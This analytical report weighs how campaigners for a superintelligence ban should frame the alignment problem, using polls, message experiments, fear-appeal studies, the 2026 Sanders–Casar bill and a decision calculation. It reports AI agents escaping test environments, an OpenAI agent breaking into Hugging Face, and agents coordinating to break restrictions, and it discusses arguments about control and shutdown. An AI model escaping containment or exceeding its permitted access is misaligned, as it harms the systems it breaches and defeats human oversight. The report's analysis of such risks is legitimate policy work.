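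The title is harder to defend by Soares's own standard. He and Yudkowsky believe that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that better methods probably exist. Adding "now" after "builds it" would bring the title closer to what they think.

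## Tests of AI risk messages on the public and on experts

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether people are more likely to support a halt when told that superintelligence can never be controlled or that it can't be controlled yet. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of the two messages, then ask everyone whether they support a halt and how much they trust the speaker. If about half of people support a halt, researchers would need $2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96+0.84)^2/0.05^2$, or about 1,570, people per message to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference. Two or three ordinary national polls combined have that many respondents.

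*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used an experiment inside a nationally representative online survey to test how wording and pictures affect support for developing, funding and banning AI. This is fairly close to testing the effect of claiming that alignment is impossible, but the study looked at the framing of AI in general rather than claims about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. The other evidence is even less direct.

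### Extinction against jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand stronger AI regulation. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

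Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method can only rank messages against each other, because every question produces one winner and one loser. If all 18 messages had convinced everybody to sign a petition, one of them would still have finished last. So although Americans seem to find jobs a better reason to act than extinction, a warning about extinction might still persuade many of them.

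The two winning themes don't depend on any claim about alignment. A perfectly aligned AI could still take someone's job or replace a child's friends. This helps campaigners who argue that even an aligned superintelligence would leave the world worse off. But a worker who fears losing her job may want retraining or a new tax rather than a halt. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected their own jobs with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to independent audits and safety testing before release, which could also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

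Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They think the sentence "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" provokes the first reaction, but concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Even if they are right, their argument would not favour either claim about alignment, since Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky both warn of extinction.

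### How far an argument moves people

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* measured changes of mind directly. The research group, which studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds in 2024, with 500 of them in the main round. It described the project as small and scrappy. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

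In the main round, 20 percent of people (about 100) raised their estimates, 15 percent (about 75) lowered them, and 65 percent didn't change them. If raising and lowering were equally likely, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percent for the real arguments, much less than Kestin and Soares found after an evening at Harvard.

The dummy argument about music did badly at raising estimates, as it should have, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Ratings of how compelling an argument is may therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes people's minds. This is a problem for the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, which is based entirely on such judgements.

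AI Impacts' first round also listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. Campaigners can't remove them in public debate, because company lobbyists will supply them. Counterarguments might weaken an impossibility claim more than a milder one, since a listener needs to imagine only one safe design to doubt that alignment is impossible, but AI Impacts did not test this.

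The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI for bad ends or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species or as an agent with the wrong goals did less well, and the appeal to expert opinion did worst. One commenter pointed out that the example of an expert estimate in this argument was 5 percent, whereas respondents had started at an average of 24 percent and a median of 11. Some people may have moved towards the experts. The same commenter doubted that these starting figures were sincere, because the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction.

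Experts are no easier to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with graduate-level or professional experience of machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about technology: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy mainly about other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a WIRED article, mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. ERA:AI, a research fellowship in Cambridge, funded the work.

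None of the passages changed opinions significantly. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect. Respondents had the highest opinion of Russell's passage. In written comments, some objected to extrapolating from a graph, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Those remarks are similar to the objections from Yampolskiy's and Stop AI's expert readers, which were mostly about overconfidence.

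Field also found that expert opinion fell into two clusters, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and one that expects an uncontrollable agent with drives of its own. Before the reading, 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The claim that nobody can ever control a superintelligence directly contradicts the view that AI is a controllable tool. Most of the 77 percent could probably support a request for evidence that the off switch will always work, which does not contradict that view.

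Experts who knew more AI safety terms were more worried. For example, 15 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn these terms, so teaching them to sceptics might not change their minds.

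### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub where developers share AI models and datasets. The agent was taking a test of its cybersecurity skills and pursued its task so aggressively that it escaped the test environment, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. A month later, Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

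Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women for its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each line.

The first round took place on 28 and 29 July. The argument in Engagious' script was that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The same sort of argument had done worst in AI Impacts' surveys.

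For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had never heard of the breach, although it had been in the news for weeks, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July seem real. Its researchers had planned to use present-day worries to introduce catastrophic risks, and had not expected to need a real example as well.

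Trippenbach and colleagues had offered a reason to expect this. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and until 2026 there were few examples of runaway AI outside films. Trippenbach and colleagues also worried that films make the danger seem unserious. Engagious' second script included an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood, and participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek* themselves. The participants seem to have used the films to make sense of the breach rather than to dismiss it.

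Engagious names no sponsor and gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so readers can't check the size of the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Either this change or the remark about science fiction could have made people more receptive. But Engagious saw the shift specifically in how participants talked about catastrophe, so the breach is the most likely explanation.

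Nobody asked these groups about a halt. The script ended with six policies:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- They would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would get more say over data centres.

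Participants had already supported all six measures in July, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners who want only such measures may not need to frighten anyone. A halt would mean giving up far more, so its supporters probably need to convince people that the danger is real.

The breach is much better evidence for the unreadiness claim than for the impossibility claim, because it shows only that one leading company could not contain its own agent in July 2026, which leaves open what engineers might manage in 2060. A campaigner could fairly tell a focus group that companies which cannot contain today's agents are not ready to build a superintelligence. If she added that nobody ever will be ready, she would be offering the kind of conjecture that conservatives rejected. OpenAI could answer even the unreadiness claim by promising to be more careful, because the missed warnings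 make the breach look like carelessness.

Campaigners can overstate even this story. If they say that the agent turned against humanity, an expert witness could easily correct them. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." His objection does not undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for a halt, which does not depend on an AI rebelling. They fear systems that pursue a goal in ways their makers never intended, and the agent did this on a small scale when it cheated on a test by breaking into another company.

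### Slowing down and stopping

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The figure was 59 percent in a Fox News poll from January, long before the Hugging Face breach.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults. Sixty-four percent said AI technology in the United States was developing "too fast", rather than "not … fast enough" or at about the right pace. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. Neither question required respondents to choose a policy, so the results don't show how many want AI development to stop.

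Two other pollsters did offer a choice between slowing and stopping that month. CBS News asked what American AI companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development". Quinnipiac University asked about companies developing "powerful AI systems" and attached a condition to both answers. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute had polled voters in June on a temporary ban, which it set against two different alternatives.

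| Poll | Stricter option | Support | Milder option | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, 2,051 adults | "Stop development" | 12% | "Slow down development" | 43% |
| Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults | Stop "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% | Slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 47% |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | Ban "for the time being" | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
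| AI Policy Institute, the same voters | Ban "for the time being" | 21% | "Regulatory guardrails" | 66% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Sixty-eight percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. In three other polls, most Republicans had agreed that AI was moving too fast.

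Support for stopping was two and a half times as high in the Quinnipiac poll as in the CBS poll a week earlier. Among people who wanted companies to either slow or stop, 39 percent chose stopping in the Quinnipiac poll, compared with 22 percent in the CBS poll. The condition may be part of the reason, because it let Quinnipiac's respondents choose to stop without giving up AI forever, while "Stop development" sounds permanent. But the word "powerful" could also explain the gap, since it may have made people think of more dangerous systems, and the two polls used different samples. The comparison is suggestive evidence that a conditional demand attracts more people than an unconditional one.

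The AI Policy Institute's results depend even more on which alternative voters were offered. The full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) describes a ban on all AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until further research could "prove that these systems would be safe". Most voters preferred this to no regulation, but only about a fifth preferred it to mandatory safety standards. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for prohibition, which seems right.

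In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can ...". This is nearly the burden-of-proof claim. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when a pollster offers no alternative, so the figure probably exaggerates support for a ban. The two questions also covered different systems, since a model can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans.

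The wording of the guardrails option matters more. AIPI described it as requiring companies to build in protections that would stop people from making bioweapons with AI and stop the AI from "evading human control". Voters who believed this had little reason to want a ban, because the milder policy would already keep AI under control. Campaigners for a halt say that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control. If they convinced voters of that, many might switch to the ban. The unreadiness claim would be enough, since a company cannot install a safeguard that nobody has invented yet. A pollster could test this by telling half the respondents that no such safeguard exists.

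People are also more willing to rule out superintelligence than to stop AI development in general. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published, 30 percent said that nobody should ever develop "Superhuman AI", defined much like superintelligence. About 34 percent more would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. A campaign for a conditional ban can appeal to both groups, but a campaign for a permanent ban starts with only the first and has to win over the larger second group. The survey asked what people want, not what they think is possible, so some of the 30 percent may believe that alignment could work and still not want the technology.

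### Fear and a workable remedy

People who hear that nobody can ever control a superintelligence might conclude that they are doomed and stop listening. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in health campaigns since the 1950s. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students either a frightening or a milder booklet about tetanus. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and planned when they would go. About 28 percent of those with a plan got vaccinated, compared with 3 percent of those without one. The more frightening booklet changed attitudes but made little difference to how many students got vaccinated.

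Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined about a hundred studies of frightening messages in 2000. Strong warnings changed behaviour most when people also heard about an effective remedy they could use. Without one, strong warnings produced the most defensive reactions, such as denial or avoiding the subject. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed studies of more than 27,000 people and also found that frightening messages worked better when they described a remedy. But they found no circumstances in which such messages backfired overall. So leaving out the remedy seems to weaken a frightening message more often than it makes the message backfire.

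A climate experiment comes closer to the case of AI, because no individual can solve either problem alone. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students articles about global warming that began identically and ended either with devastation or with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after the bleak ending. The sample was small, and the experiment measured disbelief rather than fatalism.

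Even if alignment is impossible, people can still choose not to build the system. Unlike climate campaigners, advocates of a halt would not have to ask people to give up things they use every day, because superintelligence does not exist yet. But people may not believe that a halt would work. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67 percent expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and only 23 percent expected technological limits or governments to prevent it. Since 64 percent opposed developing it under current conditions, at least 31 percent must have both opposed it and expected it. Some conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

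Campaigners therefore need to explain how a halt would work, whichever claim they make about alignment. The unreadiness claim offers a second remedy, more research, which may give people another reason for hope but may also make a halt look less necessary. The impossibility claim rules out that remedy, so it could increase support for a halt among people who think one is feasible and increase despair among those who don't. The health studies make this plausible, but nobody has tested it for AI.

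Many people already seem to be alarmed about AI without acting on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely. Only 6 percent of respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, and about nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely did not. These voters may be fatalistic, or they may hold the opinion only while a pollster is asking, and making them more certain of the danger would not help in either case.

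### Admitting uncertainty

Campaigners who avoid absolute claims may lose little trust if they express their doubt as a numerical range. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, about uncertainty in facts such as unemployment figures. When the text gave a numerical range around a figure, people trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, if at all. Vague verbal warnings that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

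Lauren Howe and colleagues reported in 2019 that admitting uncertainty could increase trust in scientists. They showed a representative sample of Americans predictions of sea level rise. People trusted climate scientists more when the prediction included both a best and a worst case than when it gave a single estimate. Adding only a worst case did not increase trust. The benefit of the full range disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

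These experiments suggest that someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 50 percent can give that range without losing much trust. Saying "It might kill us, but who knows?" would be riskier. Yampolskiy, who is nearly certain of extinction, gives no best case, and neither does the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But a range for sea levels comes from measurements and models, while estimates of extinction from AI are largely judgement, so listeners may trust such a range less.

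A speaker can make the unreadiness claim without sounding unsure. "Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence" is a confident statement about what engineers can do today, and Soares could say it as firmly as he says anything else. His uncertainty would be about the future, and he could give it as a range if asked.

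## A conditional statement and a permanent ban: the 2025 superintelligence statement and the 2026 Sanders–Casar bill

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence disagree about whether the ban should ever end. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a conditional ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI temporarily. A permanent ban depends more than any other demand on the claim that alignment is impossible, but the bill's sponsors rarely make that claim.

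### The wording of the two demands

The Future of Life Institute wants the prohibition "not lifted before" the public strongly supports development and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". "Not lifted before" sets a minimum, so governments could keep the ban for other reasons even after both conditions were met. "Will be done" is stricter than "can be done", because scientists would have to trust the companies as well as the methods. If researchers agreed on a safe design but expected competing companies to skip tests, the condition would not be met. "Controllably" rules out a superintelligence that is aligned but not controlled.

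The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of other people signed too. Stuart Russell, another signatory, described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The institute's own polling, which thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found only 5 percent support for the status quo.

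The bill makes two demands, with different endings:

| | Statement | Bill, on superintelligence | Bill, on other advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions hold | "Permanently ban" | "Temporarily pause" |
| What could end it | Scientific consensus and public support, at the earliest | A new law | A federal regulator with rules and model reviews in place |
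| Who judges | Scientists and the public, with no stated procedure | Congress | The regulator |
| Maximum prison sentence | None stated | 20 years | 20 years |

In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than most researchers do. Their definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

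Sanders and Casar announced the bill the day OpenAI released its model Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the permanent ban might cover a system that already exists.

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen writes in the libertarian magazine Reason that there are six of these, and that any one is enough to make a system illegal. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Schlangen notes that the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own description, then, the bill would outlaw some current AI, which no theorem about superintelligence can justify.

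Other listed traits include the capacity to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing or funding a system with these traits. Read literally, this would cover a safety researcher who trains a small deceptive model to study how to detect deception. Yet the new agency would need people who do this kind of research, because it would have to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

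### What the sponsors claim

Sanders and Casar talk mostly about companies having already lost control of their AI. In a letter to AI companies, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes a technology that "nobody can fully understand, predict or control". The release that announced the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites recent cases of companies' AI systems hacking into other companies, such as the Hugging Face breach. It also says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

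These are strong unreadiness claims because they are about events rather than forecasts. The sponsors also promise in their release to stop "machines humans cannot control", which could mean every possible superintelligence or only the ones that companies are about to build. Neither sponsor argues that no design could ever work. Casar was asked about a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that designs better AI in turn. He said that Congress should not let it continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation", which suggests that he thinks better control is possible.

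Sanders says that he wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar uses similar words. Taken literally, that would be a conditional ban, since it would no longer cover a system that people had learned to control. But the summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so even a perfectly controllable one would be illegal. The sponsors are therefore proposing a permanent ban, although the reason they give is only a reason to stop now.

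They could fill this gap without the impossibility claim. Sanders also says the future of humanity should not be in the hands of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and a well-aligned superintelligence might make that problem worse. But he then says the people of the world must determine that future, which would allow them to one day choose to build a superintelligence.

No later result can change the fact that companies lost control of their agents in 2026, but that fact can become out of date as an argument for the law. If those companies went ten years without an escape, opponents could quote the sponsors' speeches as a reason to repeal it. A sponsor who had claimed that control was impossible would have a ready answer, but opponents would have spent those ten years looking for a counterexample.

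### ControlAI and "Control Inversion"

Some campaigners for a ban come closer to saying that control is impossible. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies legislators, has promoted a British bill to ban superintelligence and says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. One lawmaker who supports the British ban, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says superintelligence would be "a force so uncontrollable" that building it in the UK would endanger national security. The lawmaker compares it to a rogue power inside the country's data centres, under no one's command. These comments describe superintelligence itself rather than the limits of today's methods, so a listener could easily conclude that nobody will ever control it.

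ControlAI's own plan is less absolute. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by its founder, Andrea Miotti, and his colleagues, proposed preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The plan, which rests on the unreadiness claim, is to use that time to build stable international institutions and a science of intelligence, and then to develop powerful AI that people can control.

Miotti later argued for an international treaty. According to a critic in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he warns that today's systems are approaching a sharp transition to superintelligence, after which they may escape human control and adopt their own goals. The critic calls this a familiar science fiction plot and says that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". But in 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman, although nobody had cloned a person.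 That ban had no expiry date, and its supporters did not have to show that safe cloning was impossible. They did have to define cloning, which is much easier than defining superintelligence.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes the most developed argument in this group. His *Control Inversion*, published in late 2025, says that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that this is essentially unattainable with a superintelligence. If its goals conflicted with ours, people would have to outmanoeuvre something faster and more strategic than themselves, and even if the goals matched, he says, the difference in speed and complexity would leave people in control only in name. He adds that competition would push companies to hand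 over more and more decisions in either case.

To explain the second point, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives far more slowly than everyone else in the company. The staff do weeks of work between instructions, so even loyal employees must decide nearly everything themselves. This is a good argument that people would stop running things day to day. It doesn't show that they would lose the power to stop the system, because a slow chief executive can still close a company if the staff are willing to let it close. A superintelligence's willingness to be stopped depends on its alignment, which the analogy assumes by making the staff loyal.

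Aguirre therefore comes close to claiming that control is impossible, yet the organisation he runs asks for a conditional ban. The two positions are consistent because, if he is right, the condition will never be met. A conditional ban would give him most of what a permanent ban offers without requiring him to persuade everyone else that control is impossible.

### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, opposed the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts much of their case. He is fine with a post in which Sanders called for an immediate global pause, and he has wanted an AI agency since at least 2023, when he recommended one to the Senate. He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, "until such time as we have much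 better ideas about regulation and alignment". He objects to a permanent, unilateral ban.

He prefers Aguirre's wording, which would require developers to demonstrate that a system is safe, because it gives them an incentive to make it safe. Aguirre had proposed such rules in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), along with legal limits on the computing power used to train or run a model and strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

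A company has a reason to pay for proof that a superintelligence is safe if that proof would allow it to sell the system, and little reason if sales are permanently banned. But the prospect of sales also gives the company a reason to pay for something that only looks like proof. Whether Marcus's preferred rule works depends on how well the people who check the evidence can tell the two apart.

He is only one person, but his response is clear evidence that making a ban permanent can lose support. He shares the sponsors' distrust of AI companies but objects to how long the ban would last. Saying that alignment is impossible would probably not have won him over, since he expects better ideas about alignment to emerge.

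Other opponents might have objected to any ban. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and points to benefits such as faster medical breakthroughs and higher productivity, which a conditional ban would also delay. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". He might have endorsed a conditional ban, or found the pause or the penalties excessive.

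### Signatures and surveys

The bill also has supporters inside AI companies. *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. He thought a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

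Neither man says alignment is impossible. Cerón Uribe says things could go extremely well, and Scholz qualifies both his forecast and his support for the ban. They seem to have backed a permanent ban because they wanted companies to stop and this was the bill available. Since the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, they may also have cared more about the signal than the exact wording.

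Many more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July request for tools that could slow AI down. At one count it had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI made the competition claim, describing a "deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop alone. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, had a worry closer to unreadiness, that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models.

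The difference in signatures does not show that these arguments persuade more researchers than the impossibility claim does. A request for tools can attract almost everyone who wants a ban, plus many people who would refuse to sign one. Amodei, for example, signed the statement but rejects a pause. The weaker demand would therefore get more signatures even if both petitions gave the same reasons. Employees also risk less by signing something their chief executive has signed. Finding out which argument works better would require showing employees the same demand with different reasons.

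A survey avoids some of these problems because it can reach people who wouldn't sign a statement. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that many researchers would listen to a case for restraint. But a figure that combines slowing with stopping doesn't show how many would support a ban. When CBS News offered Americans slowing and stopping as separate options, more than three times as many chose slowing.

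Researchers can also want to slow down for reasons that have little to do with extinction. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not their main concern. The two surveys don't conflict, because someone who worries most about misinformation can still want companies to slow down. But a campaigner who tells researchers that a superintelligence can never be controlled may not be addressing their reason for wanting a slower pace.

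### A calculation with invented numbers

The following calculation, which uses invented numbers, shows when the choice between a permanent and a conditional ban depends on whether alignment is possible. Let $q$ be the chance that building a superintelligence now goes well, and $p$ the chance that the safety problem can ever be solved. (In this report's first calculation, $p$ was the chance of catastrophe.) A good outcome counts as 1, a catastrophe as −9 and a world without superintelligence as 0.

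Building now is worth $q - 9(1-q)$, or $10q - 9$, so by the same rule as before it makes sense only if $q$ is above 90 percent. If $q$ is 30 percent, building is worth −6 and a permanent ban is worth 0, so the ban is much better whether $p$ is 40 percent or 100 percent.

To compare the two bans, let $s$ be the chance that people solve the problem and correctly lift the ban, if the problem is solvable. Let $f$ be the chance that they wrongly declare the condition met and cause a catastrophe. For simplicity, $f$ is the same whether or not the problem is solvable. The conditional ban is then worth $ps - 9f$, and it beats the permanent ban if $ps$ is greater than $9f$. With $s$ at 80 percent, its value is:

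| Chance that the problem is solvable ($p$) | $f$ = 2% | $f$ = 5% | $f$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.46 | +0.19 | −0.26 |
| 40% | +0.14 | −0.13 | −0.58 |
| 0% | −0.18 | −0.45 | −0.90 |

If alignment is impossible, the conditional ban is worse at every error rate in the table, because lifting it could only be a mistake. But the permanent ban can also be better when alignment is probably solvable. With $p$ at 80 percent, it is better once $f$ exceeds about 7 percent. That threshold falls to about 0.65 percent if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a good outcome is good, rather than nine times.

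Supporters of a permanent ban can argue that alignment may well be possible, but that governments and companies are too likely to believe they have achieved it when they haven't. This is a claim about how institutions fail, which voters and senators know something about, and it does not depend on any theorem.

The calculation also applies to Marcus's incentive. Suppose letting developers earn their way out of the ban raises $s$ from 80 to 90 percent but also raises $f$ from 2 to 5 percent, because companies get better at producing convincing but false evidence. With $p$ at 80 percent, the value of the conditional ban falls from 0.46 to 0.27. At these stakes, a one-point rise in wrongful approval cancels the benefit of a rise of about eleven points in success.

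Valuing a permanent ban at exactly zero overvalues it, because the ban could be repealed. Congress can repeal an ordinary law by passing another, and even national Prohibition, a constitutional amendment, lasted only from 1920 to 1933. If a permanent ban has a 2 percent chance of a wrongful repeal that ends in catastrophe, it is worth −0.18, ignoring any chance of a justified repeal. That is slightly worse than a conditional ban with $p$ at 40 percent and $f$ at 5 percent.

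No halt removes all the danger either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of when to pause, distinguishes "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model, from "state hazard", the danger that continues during a pause. A hypothetical state hazard of 0.1 percent a month adds up to a risk of about 11 percent over ten years. If a catastrophe is valued at −9, that risk lowers the expected value of halting by about 1. Halting for ten years is then better than building only if $q$ is below about 80 percent, rather than 90. Safety research on existing models could reduce the state hazard under either kind of ban.

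The largest omission is other countries. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice, and argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. In the terms used here, suppose a rival will certainly build a superintelligence if we don't, whoever builds first decides the outcome for everyone, and the chance of success is 20 percent for the rival and 30 percent for us. Letting the rival go first is then worth −7 and going first −6, so a government that cares about safety could choose to build despite a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. If both countries stopped, each would get 0.

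If nobody can ever succeed at alignment, going first is worth −9 to either country, and being more careful gains nothing. But persuading one government of this isn't enough, because it also has to believe that its rival won't build anyway. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of their bill, President Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An enforceable treaty would address his point without anyone having to settle whether alignment is possible. The bill directs the United States to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would not depend on them, and Casar said some people in the industry had objected to this.

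### Deciding that the condition holds

If the choice depends so heavily on $f$, the wording of the condition matters less than who applies it. AI companies have already set such conditions for themselves. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outran its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025. Sanders quotes all three in his letter and accuses the companies of betraying their commitments. Whether or not the accusation is fair to each of them, a company that judges whether its own condition has been met could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on what it decides.

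Scientific consensus is harder for one company to buy, but nobody has said what would count as consensus. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about what the risks are and how to address them. The paper predicts that such a survey would now produce contradictory answers and no clear majority, but that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent. It also suggests that experts could agree in the near future on when development may continue.

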